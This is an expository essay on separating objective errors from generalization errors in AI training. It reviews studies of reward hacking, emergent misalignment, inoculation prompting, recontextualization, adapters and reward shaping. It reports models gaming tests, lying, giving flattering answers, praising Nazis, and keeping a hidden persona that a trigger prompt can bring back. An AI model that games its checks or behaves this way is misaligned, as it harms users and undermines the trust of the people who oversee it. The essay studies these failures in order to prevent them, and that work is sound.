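V is the expected return on R, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose an adversary chooses the levels to maximize regret. The minimax expected regret policy is the one with the smallest regret in this worst case. If the mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary can keep moving the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it.

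By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible average return in deployment, whatever mixture of levels it meets there. This follows because, in the basic version of the theory, the policy can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on the adversary's choice of levels, and therefore on any other choice, including the deployment distribution. The result doesn't depend on the share α.

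In practice, an adversary is a program that has to find the high-regret levels. The simpler one in the experiments stores levels where the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them again. A more advanced one also makes edited copies of the stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods worked and ordinary training failed. When the advanced adversary could calculate the best possible return exactly, it did well in all three mazes at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

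Without an exact calculation of the best possible return, the method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. It had to estimate that return from the highest one achieved so far on each level, and agents seldom achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests. When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the edits could create some.

The use of regret matters here, not just training on the worst case. When the adversary selected levels with the lowest return, in most settings about 80 percent of the levels it stored for Cheese in the Corner were impossible because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agents learned very little. An impossible level gives every policy a return of 0, the lowest possible, but also a regret of 0, so an adversary that selects for high regret would not favor it.

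Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, but acknowledge that it may be wrong there in practice. This could be a serious problem when both errors are present. Suppose cupboards are very rare in training in the maze where R gives 1 for any door, including cupboard doors. An agent that walks past a cupboard to a more distant exit gives up some return under R, because later rewards count for less. It therefore has some regret under R, so an adversary would tend to pick that maze and train the agent to prefer the cupboard. A method that helps against generalization error would then make the objective error worse.

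### Is regret a different objective?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call both maximum expected value and minimax expected regret "objectives". If that is right, they addressed a generalization error by changing the objective, which might seem to show that the original objective was wrong.

The design objective, in the sense of the reward function, is the same under both methods, so the mouse gets the same reward for any given route through any maze. The new method scores a policy by its worst case instead of its average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Wentworth's definition of outer alignment includes the averaging, so on that definition this changes the outer objective.

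A third description is that the training distribution has changed. Maximizing the average return on the levels that the adversary picks amounts to minimizing the worst-case regret. The programs fit this description, since the adversary picks the levels and the learning algorithm that updates the policy is unchanged. Unlike when the coins are moved in CoinRun, nobody sets the mixture of levels in advance, because it depends on what the agent currently gets wrong.

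This last description seems the most informative because it identifies what differs from one update to the next, but the other two aren't wrong. So we can't tell which factor was at fault just by finding a remedy that works and checking what it changed. Whether the same program changes the objective depends on whether we count the averaging as part of the objective.

### What earlier training leaves behind

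The agents in CoinRun and the cheese mazes trained on one task throughout, but modern AI systems usually train in several stages with different objectives. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what happens to an agent's goals when there are two such stages.

Their agents moved through small random mazes, each containing a goal object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of +1, and every other step gave −0.1. The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, covering three colors and four shapes. They then trained copies of each on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in all. They later added agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298. To test an agent's preferences, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.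 They ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairs of objects, some with colors or shapes that no agent had trained on.

The rewards don't determine what an agent should do in these tests. For example, rewarding an agent for reaching red crosses doesn't specify whether it should prefer a blue cross or a red ring. If its designers cared about color, a preference for the blue cross would be a generalization error. But the agents' preferences were far from random. The researchers used three quarters of an agent's choices to give each object a single score. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

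On average, shape influenced these choices more than color did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The two studies used different agents, images and objects, so their results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to claim a general bias towards shape or color.

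Even within Brown and Young's experiment, the feature an agent picked up depended partly on what its training mazes contained. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. In a model the researchers fitted to all their data, a cross had a strength of 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the color of the walls.

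Goals from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, diamonds and blue things, even though the second stage never rewarded it for choosing diamonds or blue things. The rewards were correct in both stages. To avoid the leftover preference for blue, the researchers would have had to change the first stage or leave it out.

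The order of the stages also mattered when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained on the red cross alone. Its preference for red became stronger instead.

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, explains why. It gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. In the full model, some features can be learned faster than others and training on one feature can affect another, but a simplified version is enough to show the effect of training order. Suppose the target is 2, all values start at 0, and any shortfall is divided equally between the goal's two features.

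| Training order | Red | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After training on the red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 1. The red cross is therefore already worth 1 before the agent trains on it, so only 1 remains to be split between red and cross, and cross ends up worth 0.5. If the agent trains on the red cross first, cross ends up worth 1, even though the two goals are the same. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, every feature would end up worth 1 in either order. This fits the experiment, in which order had no strong effect when the goals had no feature in common.

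Order explains only a small part of the variation among all the agents. A version of the model that ignored it predicted their preferences almost as well as the full version, with an average error of 0.153 compared with 0.151. The error is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and random guessing scores 0.368. A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, at 0.204. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

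Two-stage training makes the factors harder to separate. When the second stage begins, the agent's preference for blue is already in its starting weights, which are part of its inductive bias, but the first-stage rewards produced that preference. Someone who examines only the second stage would attribute the preference to the learner alone, leaving out the earlier rewards and mazes that also contributed.

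### Honest answers and suspicious reasoning

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini misbehaved without being moved to a different task. It had to write short programs for problems that each came with some test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass them all only by writing a special case that returned the wrong answer for that input, which the researchers called a hack.

They first instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it hacked 28 percent of the time. They then sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only those that weren't hacks, using another language model as a judge and checking by hand, which left 146 examples. Finally, they trained GPT-4o-mini to reproduce these examples, including the reasoning before each program, but removed the instruction to pass the tests from the prompt.

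On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than it had before training, even though every program it had trained on was honest. When the researchers left the instruction in the prompt during training, the hacking decreased. The prompt was the only thing that differed between these two runs. (Changing the prompt between sampling and training can also be a remedy, if the change goes in the opposite direction.)

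The reasoning in the training examples probably explains the misbehavior. About half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent noted that a test case was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a program to find the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that the expected result was wrong and considered adding a condition to work around this, but then wrote a correct program. Such reasoning is a response to the instruction when the prompt includes it, but training on the reasoning without the instruction teaches the model to think about passing the tests without being asked.

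The effect of training also depended on the starting model. *Did you experiment with how the result depends on the base rate*, part of an online discussion of the experiment, reports the results of training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking increased for GPT-4o but decreased for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high rates of hacking. One reader suggested that a model that already thinks about hacking has little to learn from the reasoning and more to learn from the honest programs. For every starting model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

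Readers disagreed about how surprising this was and whether the labels were really perfect. The labels were correct for the programs, but a model that trains by reproducing examples also learns to produce the reasoning in them, and nobody had filtered the reasoning. If only the program counts as output, the feedback was good and the hacking is a generalization error. If the reasoning counts too, the feedback was partly at fault, because about a third of the examples encouraged the model to aim at passing the tests.

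The second description is closer to what the training did, because the algorithm treated the reasoning and the program alike. "Perfect labels" accurately describes the filter, but not everything the model learned to imitate. The researchers similarly concluded that training may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes. They also thought this mechanism was almost certainly not why the leading models of the time hacked.

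There was also some dispute about whether the training and test conditions matched. The researchers drew both sets of problems from the same distribution, so they argued that the training data, unlike CoinRun's, did not leave the right behavior ambiguous. One reply was that a shift remained because the training data contained only honest programs, whereas the model could produce honest or dishonest programs in the test.

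Several readers suggested training on the programs alone, without the reasoning. One expected this to remove most of the increase in hacking, and the researchers agreed the test would be valuable. If the increase remained, the reasoning couldn't be the whole explanation, and the cause would have to be in the honest programs themselves or in the choice of problems.

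## Can a failure be prevented while the faulty reward stays in place?

In CoinRun, the reward was correct and the agents still misbehaved until researchers moved some of the coins. Other researchers have instead left faulty feedback in place, changed something else, and checked whether the failure went away.

If a change prevents the failure while the faulty feedback stays in place, the feedback wasn't enough to cause the failure by itself. Correcting the feedback might also have prevented the failure, so it may still have contributed. Testing this requires training a comparison model on corrected feedback, which only some researchers did.

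### Larger networks and faulty rewards

One option is to change how capable the agent is. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied capability in four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward, which measures what the designers want, and at least one proxy reward with a plausible fault, making nine proxies in all. They trained each agent only on a proxy, then evaluated it with the true reward.

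In one traffic task, the true reward favored short commutes, while the proxy favored a high average speed. The agent controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp. Agents with small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the passengers in the stopped car were stuck. The small and large networks were trained with the same reward and traffic, and differed only in size.

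With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size. More capable agents did not do worse with the other four proxies. One of these rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more game points, the true reward.

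A faulty reward may do little harm until the learner is good enough to exploit it, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested. A smaller network would have prevented the traffic failure without any change to the reward, but few developers would want to give up capability for this. Still, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals to limit optimization power as a protection against faulty objectives. Pan and colleagues had no comparison agents trained on the true reward, so we can't tell from their experiment how much fixing the reward would have helped at each network size.

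### Insecure code, and the same code for a class

The next experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished language model, usually on a small set of examples. The model learns to reproduce the example answers, so these answers are its feedback, and the feedback is faulty if the answers are bad.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The resulting model misbehaved far outside programming. It praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

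Both errors seem present here. The feedback was faulty because it taught the model to give users insecure code. But none of the examples praised Nazis, so the broader misbehavior also depended on how the model generalized.

Betley and colleagues trained two further sets of models as controls. One received the same requests with secure code as the answers, which amounts to repairing the feedback. The other received the same insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the failure could be prevented either by correcting the code or by keeping it and changing the request. The researchers explained the second result by saying that a model can make sense of insecure code in a teaching example without supposing that the assistant is malicious.

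Later work has reproduced the main effect in other settings. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares fine-tuning on secure and insecure code in four model families and reports that insecure code reduced alignment in all four. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on incorrect advice in other domains has the same effect, and subtly wrong advice causes slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

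The teaching control has held up less well. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated it with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. They then put the same questions in a message from someone who was preparing class materials and said the answer would contain no intentional errors. On average, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples reached only 0.3 percent, so the size of the effect depends on the model. For GPT-4.1, changing the request in the training examples left some of the misbehavior in place, but only for prompts that resembled those examples.

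### Asking for the bad behavior in training

In October 2025, two groups turned the idea behind the teaching control into a general method called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts, telling the model to produce the unwanted behavior, but leave the example answers unchanged. They remove the instruction when the model goes into use.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with math problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on them normally learns both habits. When the training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

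The method was also tested on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt almost completely prevented the broad misbehavior that three sets of examples, including the insecure code, otherwise caused, but the models trained on insecure code still wrote it.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four tasks. For each task, they also trained models on a repaired set of examples.

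| Task | Problem with the training examples | Added instruction | Repaired examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python problems | The code returns the value that the test expects without solving the problem | Write code that works only on the given test | Correct solutions |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambiance always have high scores | Reviews in the ambiance category score higher | No link between ambiance and score |
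| Greatest common divisors | The user's answer is always right, so the model always agrees | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | Some examples correct the user |
| Replying to Reddit posts | The replies are persuasive but abusive | Write a mean and disrespectful reply | Replies that aren't abusive |

Wichers and colleagues describe all four tasks as training on misspecified data. But by the definitions used here, only the Python and Reddit examples contain clearly faulty feedback. In the review task, the researchers created the misleading pattern by selecting which reviews to include, without giving any review a wrong score. In the arithmetic task, the user was right in every example, so a model that learns from them to agree with wrong answers has made a generalization error. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behavior in all four tasks, so we can't infer from its success which kind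 of error was present.

In the Python task, every inoculation prompt reduced cheating and increased the number of correct solutions. With two of the four prompts, the model was better at the task after training than before, even though it had trained only on examples of cheating. In the review task, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. The exact wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well in the arithmetic task, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

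*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports cheating rates for a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a version of the Python task. The model cheated on 96.3 percent of new problems without inoculation and on 4.9 percent with a variant of inoculation prompting. But this variant also adds clean examples to the training set, which partly repairs the feedback, so the drop can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

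### Why should asking for a behavior prevent it?

Both groups give much the same explanation. Training changes a model to reduce the difference between what it does and what the feedback rewards. If the prompt already makes the model cheat, there is less difference to remove, so the model changes less.

Wichers and colleagues put this in a simple formula. With shorter symbols, it is

A = B + k(F − P)

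Here B is how much the model shows the behavior under an ordinary prompt before training, and A is how much it does so afterwards. P is how much it shows the behavior before training when the prompt asks for it. F is the level the feedback favors. The formula assumes that training brings the behavior to F under the training prompt, and k is the fraction of this change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

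Suppose the model never cheats under ordinary prompts before training, the feedback favors cheating 100 percent of the time, and k is 1. If training uses ordinary prompts, P and B are both 0, and the trained model always cheats. If training instead uses an instruction that already makes the model cheat 80 percent of the time before training, training adds only the remaining 20 points, and the model then cheats 20 percent of the time under ordinary prompts. If training uses ordinary prompts and repaired feedback, F is 0 and the trained model never cheats.

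Under the formula, developers can therefore reduce the failure by repairing the feedback to lower F, strengthening the instruction to raise P, or lowering k so that less of what the model learns carries over. Because k multiplies the difference between F and P, the effect of repairing the feedback depends on k. This kind of interaction makes it hard to divide the failure into shares.

The evidence fits the formula moderately well. Instructions usually protected the model better if they made it misbehave more before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. The fifth was a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, yet some still protected it, which the formula can't explain. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers measured eight traits under four combinations of feedback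 and instruction. The values of k were consistently close to 1, and a little lower for large changes.

In the same test, the researchers wanted the model to learn empathy from answers that were both empathetic and playful. They inoculated it against playfulness with an instruction to give playful answers, but as a side effect, the model didn't learn empathy either. The instruction had also made the untrained model more empathetic, which left it with less empathy to learn.

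### Does the behavior go away or wait for a prompt?

A less reassuring explanation for why inoculation works is that the model may learn the bad behavior in full, but only as a response to the training prompt. It would then look well behaved in any test that leaves the prompt out.

This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because any fixed training prompt should then work. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt, which closely resembled one of their successful prompts but didn't mention errors in the code, failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that irrelevant instructions, such as not to write in C#, did much worse than relevant ones.

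Still, the training prompt often becomes a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples that give it a hidden Hitler persona, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models called themselves Hitler in 31 percent of answers when asked for their name in a particular format. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1 percent of the time when there was no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). When the researchers put the training instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

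Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt had similar problems. Some gave misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest, but the original model and models trained on secure code did not.

Training a model on its own answers seems to help. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, about 12 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with about 22 percent if it had trained on another model's. The version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment with prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt. Results for two other models were mixed.

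This matters because reinforcement learning normally uses the model's own answers, and results there also vary. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time when the training prompt included the inoculation instruction, and almost never after the instruction was removed. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports hacking rates of 23 to 45 percent after inoculation, depending on the system prompt, and calls the suppression partial and inconsistent. Anthropic has had better results in its own training, where inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent. Africa and Holmes note that the company has since used the method in some high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6.

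### Putting the bad behavior in an adapter

A prompt can protect a model from learning a behavior only if the prompt can elicit that behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a network and later remove.

They first train an adapter on examples of only the unwanted behavior. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on examples that show both wanted and unwanted behavior. The first adapter already supplies the unwanted behavior, so the second can fit the examples without learning as much of it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second. The faulty examples are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. They also train models on repaired examples for comparison.

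One test used French answers written in a cipher the model didn't know. The model was meant to learn French but not the cipher. No instruction could make the untrained model use the cipher, and inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning it. With the adapter, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher. Adapters also worked against hate speech, which the untrained model refused to produce when asked.

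The adapter has to contain the right behavior. When the researchers attached one with random weights of the same overall size, the models turned out much like those trained without protection. An adapter trained on an irrelevant trait helped somewhat, but less than the correct one.

Removing the adapter also removes an obvious trigger. In three setups where harmless-looking prompts could still trigger the misbehavior after inoculation prompting, the researchers found no new triggers added by the basic adapter. An automated search didn't find any either, though this is only weak evidence that none exist.

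The main drawback is that the model may learn less of what its developers want. More elaborate versions of the adapter retained more of the wanted behavior, but brought back some of the triggers. On average over nine setups, the adapters offered a better trade-off than the alternatives, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better. Africa and Holmes got a worse result when they tested an adapter on reckless advice about extreme sports. It made the misbehavior harder to trigger in two of three models, but erased the trait they wanted to keep, a habit of including historical background.

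The researchers' own alternative inoculates the model with an invented token, a unit of text that users can't type. In the sports task, a Qwen model inoculated in English gave misaligned answers 32 percent of the time when the English inoculation prompt was typed in, while one inoculated with the token did so only 0.1 percent of the time on the same prompt. The method failed against sycophancy and harassment, and half of its training pairs were clean, so it too partly repairs the feedback. It also doesn't delete the behavior, because the researchers used access to a Gemma model's weights to find strings of text that brought most of it back.

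### Changing the prompt after the model has answered

Inoculation prompting was designed for a fixed set of examples. In *recontextualization*, the model produces its own answers, and the prompt changes between answering and training. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, leave the faulty reward as it is and repeat four steps:

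1. The model answers prompts that discourage the misbehavior, for instance by telling it to be honest.
2. The usual reward function scores the answers.
3. The developers replace the prompts with ones that permit or request the misbehavior.
4. The model trains on the high-scoring answers as if it had given them in reply to the new prompts.

Training on a good answer teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehavior, while training on a bad answer teaches it to give such answers only when the prompt permits them. This change of prompt is the reverse of the one that increased cheating in the experiment with perfect labels.

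The method worked against four kinds of misbehavior: satisfying crude measures of quality at the expense of the answer, writing special-case code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the function that checks the code, and sycophancy.

For the first of these, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini tasks with crude measures of success, such as whether an answer contained certain keywords. They had the model write 50 answers to each prompt, then trained it on the highest-scoring ones. When the prompt stayed the same throughout, the model increasingly tailored its answers to the measure, even if the prompt told it not to. Switching to a more permissive prompt for training prevented this increase and could reduce the behavior below its original level. A general request to overfit to the measure worked better than a description of the particular trick, so developers may not need to predict exactly how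 a model will cheat.

In the coding task, the model saw three tests, the first of which was always wrong, and its reward was the number of tests it passed. Ordinary training made the model special-case the tests more often. The best results came from prompting the model to write a general solution, then training it on its answers as if the prompt had told it to do anything to pass the tests.

The sycophancy experiment rewarded both quality and flattery. The model trained with recontextualization was less sycophantic than the one trained ordinarily, and its answers were about as good. But it was worse at following precise instructions. On a standard test of that ability, the model scored 60.1 before training, 57.6 after ordinary training and about 55.5 after recontextualization. Training a model on honest answers to prompts that ask it to lie or flatter could plausibly have this side effect.

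The researchers also tested recontextualization with a reward that was nearly right, which comes close to testing it with a repaired one. They trained a model to write emails, using a reward that relied on an automated lie detector. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2 to 4.4 percent, slightly more than recontextualization, which reduced it to 6.0 percent.

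With a detector that caught only 70 percent of lies, recontextualization led to less deception than ordinary training. But the researchers later found that random prompt changes worked about as well. Changing the prompts had pushed many updates outside the range that the training algorithm accepts, so the model learned less from the faulty reward. This result therefore doesn't show that the content of the prompts mattered. The experiment with crude measures is better evidence that it did, because irrelevant prompts didn't help there.

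### What does a changed prompt change?

Tan and colleagues consider it an advantage that inoculation doesn't require changing the training objective. Wichers and colleagues write that they change their instructions to match the feedback, whereas others would change the feedback to match the task. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as putting the training data in a different context, which stops the faulty part of the reward from affecting behavior in deployment.

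The reward is a function R(x, y) of a prompt x and an answer y. In the Python task, R is high for a cheat that passes the test, whatever the prompt. Inoculation changes x and leaves R the same, so the model never receives a reward for cheating in reply to an ordinary request. By the definitions used here, this is a change to the training distribution, like moving the coins in CoinRun. But moving the coins made the training levels more like the test levels, whereas inoculation makes the training prompts less like the ones the model will receive in use.

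The new prompt can also affect whether the feedback counts as faulty. Rewarding a cheat is a mistake if the user wanted a working program, but not if the user asked for a cheat. Suppose an inoculated model still sometimes cheats on ordinary requests. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, this is a generalization error under Shah's generalization-based definition, because every cheat in training was what the prompt asked for. Without the added instruction, the same cheating would be an objective error, even though the scoring program and the example answers are identical in both cases. So whether the faulty reward "stays in place" depends on whether we mean the scoring program or the match between what it rewards and what the prompt requests.

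The prompt doesn't change the learner's starting weights or its optimizer, but its effect depends on them. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and the model continued to speak Spanish as Bob. When the second stage used an ordinary prompt instead, the model spoke German as Bob too. When they skipped the first stage, so that training on the German answers began from different weights, "You are Alice" no longer stopped German from spreading to other prompts.

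Adapters are easier to classify. They change the network but not the examples or prompts, so they are a change to the learner. Yet Riché and colleagues think adapters and inoculation prompts work by the same basic mechanism. If they are right, changing the training distribution and changing the learner can prevent the same failure in much the same way.

Recontextualization leaves R unchanged, but it is harder to classify. It could be a change to the training data, since it pairs answers with new prompts. It could also be a change to the learning algorithm, since it uses the reward for an answer to one prompt to adjust how the model responds to another.

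The formula from Wichers and colleagues doesn't separate the factors completely either. F depends only on the feedback, but P, the amount of misbehavior the instruction produces before training, depends on both the instruction and the starting model. And k depends on how the model generalizes between two particular prompts, so it isn't a property of the learner alone.

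## Can the objective be separated from the inductive bias?

Most training programs compute the reward in one file and define the sources of inductive bias, such as the network, its starting weights and the optimizer, in others. But a developer can sometimes move a term from the reward to the starting values, or from the optimizer to the loss, and still get the same trained system. Whether we blame the objective or the inductive bias for a misbehavior may then depend on which of two equivalent programs the developer wrote.

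### Rewards for getting closer

Agents learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so developers often add shaping rewards along the way, but these can go wrong. Suppose an agent starts in a hall next to a room that has an exit. It earns 10 for leaving through the exit, and the discount factor γ is 0.8, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth. A developer adds a bonus of 5 for entering the room. An agent that enters the room and then leaves earns 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13. An agent that walks back and forth between the hall and the room forever earns the bonus on every second step, which is worth 5 / (1 − 0.64), or about 13.9, so the best policy is never to leave. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a real case from 1998, in which an agent learning to steer a bicycle got rewards for moving closer to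 its goal and learned to circle it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The developer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the original reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the example, let Φ be 5 for the room and 0 for the hall and the exit. Entering the room now earns 0.8 × 5 − 0 = 4, and going back to the hall earns −5. A round trip is worth 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by walking back and forth.

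The same cancellation happens along any path, since whatever the agent gains by arriving in a state it loses, after discounting, when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of 0, the shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by this amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the rewards, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless we know more about the environment.

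### The same hints as starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a developer can leave these shaping rewards out and change the agent's starting values instead. The proof concerns Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of Q-values. Each one estimates the total future reward from taking an action a in a state s. After every move, the agent updates one entry:

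Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The table follows two agents through the same four moves, with α = 0.5. One agent receives shaping rewards and starts with Q-values of 0, while the other receives no shaping rewards but starts with each Q-value equal to Φ(s).

| Move | Original reward | Shaping reward | Q-value with shaping | Q-value with changed starting values |
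| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall to room | 0 | 4 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 |
| Room to hall | 0 | −5 | 0 → −1.7 | 5 → 3.3 |
| Hall to room | 0 | 4 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| Room to exit | 10 | −5 | 0 → 2.5 | 5 → 7.5 |

Each move changes both agents' Q-values by the same amount. In the room, both now value the exit 4.2 higher than going back to the hall. If they choose actions by comparing Q-values, they will behave alike.

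The result holds only if both agents have the same experiences and the same learning rate, and if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as they do under most common methods. Agents that meet the other two conditions will also have the same experiences if they use the same random numbers, because they will make the same choices. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that terminal states need a potential of 0, and that the equivalence fails if the potential function changes during training. Wiewiora left the case of continuous states open. In a neural network, one weight affects the values of many states, so a developer can't set the starting values one by one. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions "unrealistically strict".

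Where they do hold, the same failure can get either of our two labels. Suppose a developer gives a cupboard too high a potential and stops training while the agent still prefers the cupboard to the exit. If the potential is in the reward, the reward file will show a reward for entering the cupboard, and anyone who reads it will probably call the failure an objective error. If the potential is in the starting values, the reward file has no fault, and the failure looks like a generalization error. Yet the two agents had the same preferences throughout training.

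We could say that potential-based shaping is never an objective error, because it doesn't change which policy is best. This rule is sensible, but it counts the shaping terms in the reward file as part of the inductive bias.

Developers also edit the reward to compensate for an inductive bias, such as badly chosen starting values. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid with a shaping reward based on what should be an ideal potential function, the true value of each state. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 converged quickly, while those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Because starting values can be difficult to change in a deep network, Müller and Kudenko worked out how to compensate for them by adding a constant to the potential function. The constant can't apply to terminal states, so it may create the wrong incentives for ending an episode.

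### Is weight decay part of the objective?

Weight decay is a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small. At each step, the optimizer multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 before making its usual update:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ)

Here θ is the list of weights, f is the training loss, ∇f is its gradient, and λ sets the strength of the decay. Written this way, weight decay is part of the optimizer and therefore of the inductive bias.

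Suppose we replace the decay with a penalty in the loss, so that training minimizes f(θ) + (λ′/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of the penalty is λ′θ, so each step subtracts an extra αλ′θ, which equals the decay when λ′ = λ/α. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) state this as a proposition about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. The two programs take identical steps, but the second has the preference for small weights in its objective.

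A Bayesian statistician would describe the preference as a prior, a judgment about which weights are plausible before seeing any data. Suppose the prior for each weight is a bell curve centered on 0 with variance σ², and f is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the training data. By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights given the data are those that minimize f(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2σ²). This is the penalized loss again, with λ′ = 1/σ², so a narrower prior corresponds to a stronger penalty.

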